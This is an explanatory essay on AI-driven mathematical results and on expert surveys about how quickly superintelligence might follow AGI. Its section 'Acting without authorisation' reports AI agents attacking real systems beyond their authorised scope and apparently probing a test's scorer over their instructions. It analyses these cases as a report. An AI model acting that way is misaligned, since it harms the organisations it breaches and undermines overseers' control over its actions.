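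The test probably understates what Astra can do, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. An OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of Erdős's conjecture about unit distances filled 18 pages, but the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines. The score also doesn't measure originality. *FrontierMath Erdős*, the benchmark's paper, notes that some solutions recombine known results and techniques in ways that can amount to real research, and that it can be hard to judge how much of a solution is new.

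### A disputed enzyme

Credit is harder to settle outside mathematics. Reuters reported on 23 September that Anthropic said Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

Both accounts could be true, since Claude may have added something useful to work that was already well advanced. Laboratory tests can show what an enzyme does, but not who first understood it. To settle that, outsiders would need to see what the scientists told Claude and what it added. Until they can, the case is weak evidence that AI makes biological discoveries by itself.

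### Two results on the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and the hypothesis is that they all lie on one particular line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. Claude played a large part in two separate results about the hypothesis.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had proved that at least 67.2% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to try to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all of them do. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. He asked again, and Claude spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which ran thousands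 of numerical checks and reviewed each other's work.

Claude got the new bound by combining recent work by several mathematicians with a paper by Enrico Bombieri from 2000. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians validated the argument, two outside experts examined it, and another Anthropic employee worked with Claude to produce a Lean version. Scientific American's *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* reported that mathematicians were impressed but that nobody was closer to proving the hypothesis itself.

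Sumner couldn't follow the mathematics, and after the first request he mainly contributed encouragement, such as telling Claude to keep going. Anthropic thinks this helped Claude overcome its initial doubts that it could make progress. Claude had the technical ability but underestimated it, which fits the claim by Johnson and colleagues that AI is weak at assessing its own abilities.

The second result was a proof of the hypothesis. Alpöge released it on his own website on 20 November, as a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code. He had developed it with an internal version of Claude, but Anthropic took no part in the announcement. No human could check a proof of that length by reading it. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared it correct after four checks:

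1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not an easier one.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step.

Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and also covers a family of related functions. He ran his checks with Claude Code, but the verdict comes from the checkers rather than from the AI. The checkers are conventional programs that follow fixed logical rules, and anyone can run them again. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* adds that a bug in one checker is unlikely to appear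 in another.

This is very strong evidence that the proof is valid, but it doesn't show how much of the thinking was Claude's. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account that he directed the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics. He wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Someone without his training might not have found the approach, and he evidently could not have finished the proof alone.

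Fields Medal winner James Maynard was excited by the proof but found it slightly unsatisfying that it came from AI, and noted that nobody yet fully understood it. Brian Conrad criticised Alpöge for publishing the proof without fully understanding it, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). On the same day, Conrad's former student Alessandro Masullo released his own incomplete proof, which he had worked on for nearly 12 years without AI and which Conrad considered credible.

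By December no journal had published a complete account that people could read, and the Clay Institute had not decided whether Alpöge could receive the prize. Its rules require publication, followed by at least two years in which mathematicians come to accept the result.

### Exploring, transforming and choosing problems

The August bound is a clear example of what Boden calls combining, because its main ingredients were already in the literature. Most of the other results look like exploration that pushed accepted methods further. In the Navier–Stokes case, Martínez-Zoroa took the step closest to a transformation. He built a method for finding blow-ups without the computer simulations that most specialists were using.

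The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best candidate for an AI discovery that transforms its field. Early reviewers say that one of its core ideas is to carry over methods from the Weil conjectures, which include a version of the hypothesis for number systems with finitely many elements. Mathematicians proved that version decades ago and have long hoped to do something similar for the ordinary integers, but the way the new proof does this may be original. Mathematicians will have to understand the proof before they can tell whether it changes how their field works or applies known tools on an enormous scale.

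Humans found the questions that these systems became famous for answering. Riemann, Erdős and others posed them, and generations of mathematicians decided which ones mattered. The August bound is a partial exception because nobody had asked Claude for it, but mathematicians had been trying to raise that percentage for decades. Even OpenAI's decision to attempt the Millennium problems followed a rumour about other people's work. Terence Tao, quoted in Willison (2026), warned that such races give mathematicians a reason to stop sharing promising ideas.

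Tao also expects mathematicians to keep deciding which results matter and what research should aim for, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. AI may get better at this too, but the skill is harder to train because it may take decades to learn whether a question was worth asking. Researchers could test this skill by mixing AI's conjectures with mathematicians', hiding who wrote each one, and seeing which ones specialists choose to spend time on.

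### Acting without authorisation

Systems of similar capability have also done things their developers had not allowed. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

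Faulty test set-ups explain part of this. Anthropic said that its tests were misconfigured, and a model that expects to attack practice targets may not realise that it has reached a real one. A careful person would still stop to check, so a bad set-up doesn't rule out bad judgement. It also can't explain the results of a UK AI Security Institute simulation that included targets outside the assignment. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on those targets in 29.2% of runs, The Next Web reported. The older, less capable GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

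It is harder to tell poor judgement from different goals. METR concluded that the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. Training may have taught them to prioritise scores over their instructions, or they may have been pursuing the assigned task without considering whether the means were acceptable. Researchers could test this by asking the same model, in a separate conversation, whether such an action is allowed. If it fails to see the problem, its judgement is at fault. If it answers no but acts anyway when a score depends on it, more understanding probably won't help, and developers will have to change its goals.

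## What experts and forecasters expect after AGI

Researchers have surveyed AI experts since 2012 about what would follow human-level AI, and the answers have hardly changed. The typical expert gives about a 10% chance that machines would far surpass people within two years of matching them, and a 50 to 75% chance that they would do so within thirty years. Some people at the leading AI companies expect much faster progress.

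### How soon machines would far surpass people

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey of four groups of experts, conducted in 2012 and 2013. Müller and Bostrom asked them to assume that a machine would one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and then to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point and within thirty years.

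AI Impacts, a research project that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, has asked a similar question several times. Its starting point is more demanding: machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then asked how likely machines were to become "vastly better than humans at all professions", according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The table gives the median answers, including the earlier ones collected in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

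| Survey | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 (whole survey) | 10% | 75% |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | about 210 | 10% | 50% |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 371 | 10% | 60% |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 282 | 10% | 60% |

If the chance were the same every year, a 60% chance within thirty years would imply a 50% chance within about 23 years and a 6% chance within the first two. The respondents' answer of 10% for the first two years suggests that they thought a sudden jump somewhat more likely than a constant yearly chance would imply, though a group's median answers need not match any one person's view.

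Oddly, the two-year figure stayed at 10% between the 2016 and 2023 surveys, even though the date by which researchers gave human-level AI an even chance moved from 2061 to 2047. They may have seen the next step as a separate problem that they could learn little about from new models. Or 10% may just be what people write when they think something is possible but unlikely.

The median answers also differed widely between groups. Among the people Müller and Bostrom contacted through two conferences on AGI, the median probability of superintelligence within thirty years of AGI was 90%. Among the hundred most-cited AI researchers, of whom 29 replied, it was 50%. The conference group supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and its members knew the organisers, who had told them that the answers would be used in Bostrom's book on superintelligence. The overall median of 75% therefore probably reflects the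 views of people who already took the idea seriously more than those of the field as a whole.

AI Impacts collected answers for its next edition in December 2024 and published them in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the forecast date for human-level AI had moved again, to 2042. It also covers the dangers of AI, but not how long superintelligence would take to follow. The 2023 figures are best treated as a record of past opinion, because researchers gave them before AI wrote most of the code at the companies that develop it.

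In a more recent but much smaller poll from October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 22% thought that AGI already existed, and about 6% thought that superintelligence did, so at least 16% believed that AGI had arrived without becoming superintelligence. That counts slightly against an immediate jump from AGI to superintelligence, though it depends on how recently they thought AGI had arrived. 26% thought that AI could already improve itself recursively, slightly more than thought AGI existed, so at least some evidently did not regard AGI as a requirement for self-improvement.

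### Whether there would be an intelligence explosion

In 2023 AI Impacts asked another 299 respondents about a version of Good's argument: if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Of these, 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 24% gave it about even odds, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* concludes that the median researcher did not expect an intelligence explosion but took the possibility seriously.

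A third group of 298 respondents estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The median estimate was 20% within two years of human-level AI and 80% within thirty. Both figures are higher than those for machines vastly better than people. Respondents may have expected enormous numbers of merely human-level machines to speed up technology. But different people answered the two questions, and the gap may come from the wording.

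*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities, who disagreed about when AI might start improving itself and whether an intelligence explosion was possible. They were discussing exponential growth in AI's abilities, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for infinite growth. Exponential growth is a weaker condition, so someone could consistently expect it and still reject infinite growth.

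### Forecasts of rapid progress

In a 2025 pilot study by METR, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would triple in speed by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. METR later found a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, which makes both estimates look rather low, though the finding covers only one company. Even a threefold acceleration would be much slower than an intelligence explosion.

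In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave about a 30% chance that by 2027 an AI would build its own successor with no human involvement, and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder. His forecast is about who builds the successor, which might be only slightly better than its predecessor.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, has superintelligence arriving about a year after AI surpasses the best human programmers. A superhuman programmer need not be an AGI, so the scenario leaves even less time between AGI and superintelligence. The group, led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, acknowledged wide uncertainty and has since moved the starting date more than once.

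Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think preliminary evidence suggests this could happen, and they urge governments to prepare. They report some tentative extrapolations in which, by mid-2028, AI completes research projects that take people months. They calculate that if AI then took over all AI research, AI progress could reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half. This assumes that returns to research stay as high as some estimates from past data and that no shortage slows progress.

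The paper has 22 authors, including Clark, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Four list a company that develops AI among their affiliations, but most work at universities or policy institutes, so it would be hard to dismiss the paper as advertising. Still, people who thought the idea far-fetched would have had little reason to sign it.

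Chan and colleagues say AI could become superhuman in fields such as cybersecurity and mathematics long before it became superhuman in general. They also think even a generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, since someone would still have to run experiments, build supply chains and comply with regulations.

### Warnings, doubts and interests

In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that what people did over the next year would matter greatly. According to Common Dreams, he thought coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human abilities. AI might then outperform the best humans in nearly every field. He warned that people could lose control of such a system and asked the industry to question whether superintelligence was inevitable.

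Wang runs Meta's Superintelligence Labs, so when he warns that superintelligence is close, he is also telling investors and recruits that his laboratory is working on something enormously powerful. But the warning also invites regulation that could harm Meta, so self-interest doesn't fully explain it. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with much of the post but noticed that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. The post is weak evidence about timing because it gives no probabilities. It will be hard to tell later whether Wang was right, whereas Clark's forecast can be checked within a few years.

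Some critics reject the prediction outright. The physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote that there was no risk of superintelligence coming, and that the danger came from the people who controlled the technology. She has no obvious commercial stake in AI, but it isn't her field.

The best-known sceptics within the field make a narrower claim. In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI, and Yann LeCun called large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. Both also have a stake in the debate, since Marcus has built much of his public career on criticising the industry's claims and LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded a company developing a different kind of AI.

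Their objections mainly concern how and when AI will reach human level. Someone could accept all of them and still expect the first real AGI to become superintelligent within months. LeCun has said that machines will eventually surpass people in every field, though he expects this to happen gradually. His view is therefore closer to the median survey respondent's than to Prescod-Weinstein's.

### Creative milestones

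In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts also asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 tasks, a few of them creative. The researchers expected AI to be able to produce a Top 40 pop song and a New York Times bestseller before 2030, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*. They thought there was at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could write a song that people could not distinguish from a popular musician's new work.

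These milestones are easy to check, but they would be poor evidence of superhuman creativity. People write nearly all the songs in the Top 40 each week. A bestseller may closely follow a familiar formula, and imitating a musician means staying within a style that somebody else invented. An AI could do all of this without going beyond what Boden calls exploratory creativity.

None of the tasks tests wisdom, such as giving good advice about a marriage or admitting that a decision has no right answer. The task that comes closest to testing relational skill is telephone banking, where the AI has to serve customers as well as human operators do without annoying them more, but doesn't have to keep a promise or comfort anyone.

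The surveys provide almost no evidence about whether experts expect superhuman wisdom. Their general questions cover "all professions", including judges, therapists and novelists, and a machine vastly better than humans at all of them would presumably need wisdom. But AI Impacts counted a machine as vastly better if it was either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper, so an AI therapist no better than a human one would qualify if it cost almost nothing. The definition of human-level AI also excludes tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury. That could exclude some comforting, since people value sympathy more when they think it comes from a person.

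### How far to trust the forecasts

Small changes in wording can move the answers by decades. In 2023, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than workers by 2047. When AI Impacts asked other researchers when machines could do every occupation, the answer was 2116. The two dates should be close, because occupations are made up of tasks, but they were still 56 years apart in the 2024 edition of the survey. A difference of a few years between forecasts therefore means little, as does the fall from 75% to 60% in the first table.

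The survey question also starts later than AGI, with machines that outperform workers at every task. Such machines are well beyond AGI, which only has to match people, so going from AGI to superintelligence could take longer than the answers imply.

Only 15% of the people invited to these surveys replied in 2023, and 10% in 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* found that most groups responded at similar rates, although researchers with over 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to take part as researchers in general. Such comparisons can't show whether people with strong opinions about AI were more likely to reply. Staff at the leading companies see unreleased models, but Portfolio adds that the 2024 edition probably underrepresents them because they now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts took its names.

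Experts have made mistakes in both directions. Müller and Bostrom recount a poll from the early 1970s in which 17% of the computer scientists questioned expected computers to reach adult human intelligence in about twenty years. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41% of those voting thought machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) attributes academics' caution partly to earlier periods when the field promised too much and lost its reputation.

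Recent forecasts that proved wrong have mostly underestimated AI progress. Researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI would need about 27 years to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, according to VentureBeat. By November 2026, OpenAI and a mathematician working with Claude had each announced a proof of one of those problems. Both proofs have passed computer checks but await formal acceptance. If the proofs are correct, the forecast was about 24 years too late. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of the experts still gave AI no more than a 30% chance of solving such a problem by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran that survey, has since said that benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

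General forecasting skill doesn't settle the matter either. Superforecasters were more sceptical than experts in METR's pilot study, but less sceptical in spring 2026, when the Forecasting Research Institute asked how soon AI would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028 and the median expert by 2030.

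This record is a good reason to think the surveys' dates for human-level AI are too late, at least for mathematics and programming. It is a weaker reason to shorten the forecast interval between human-level AI and superintelligence, because nobody has yet been able to check a forecast of that interval. The surprises have also come mostly in tasks whose results can be checked, so an expert who badly underestimated AI's progress in mathematics might still be right about how slowly machines will learn to give wise advice.
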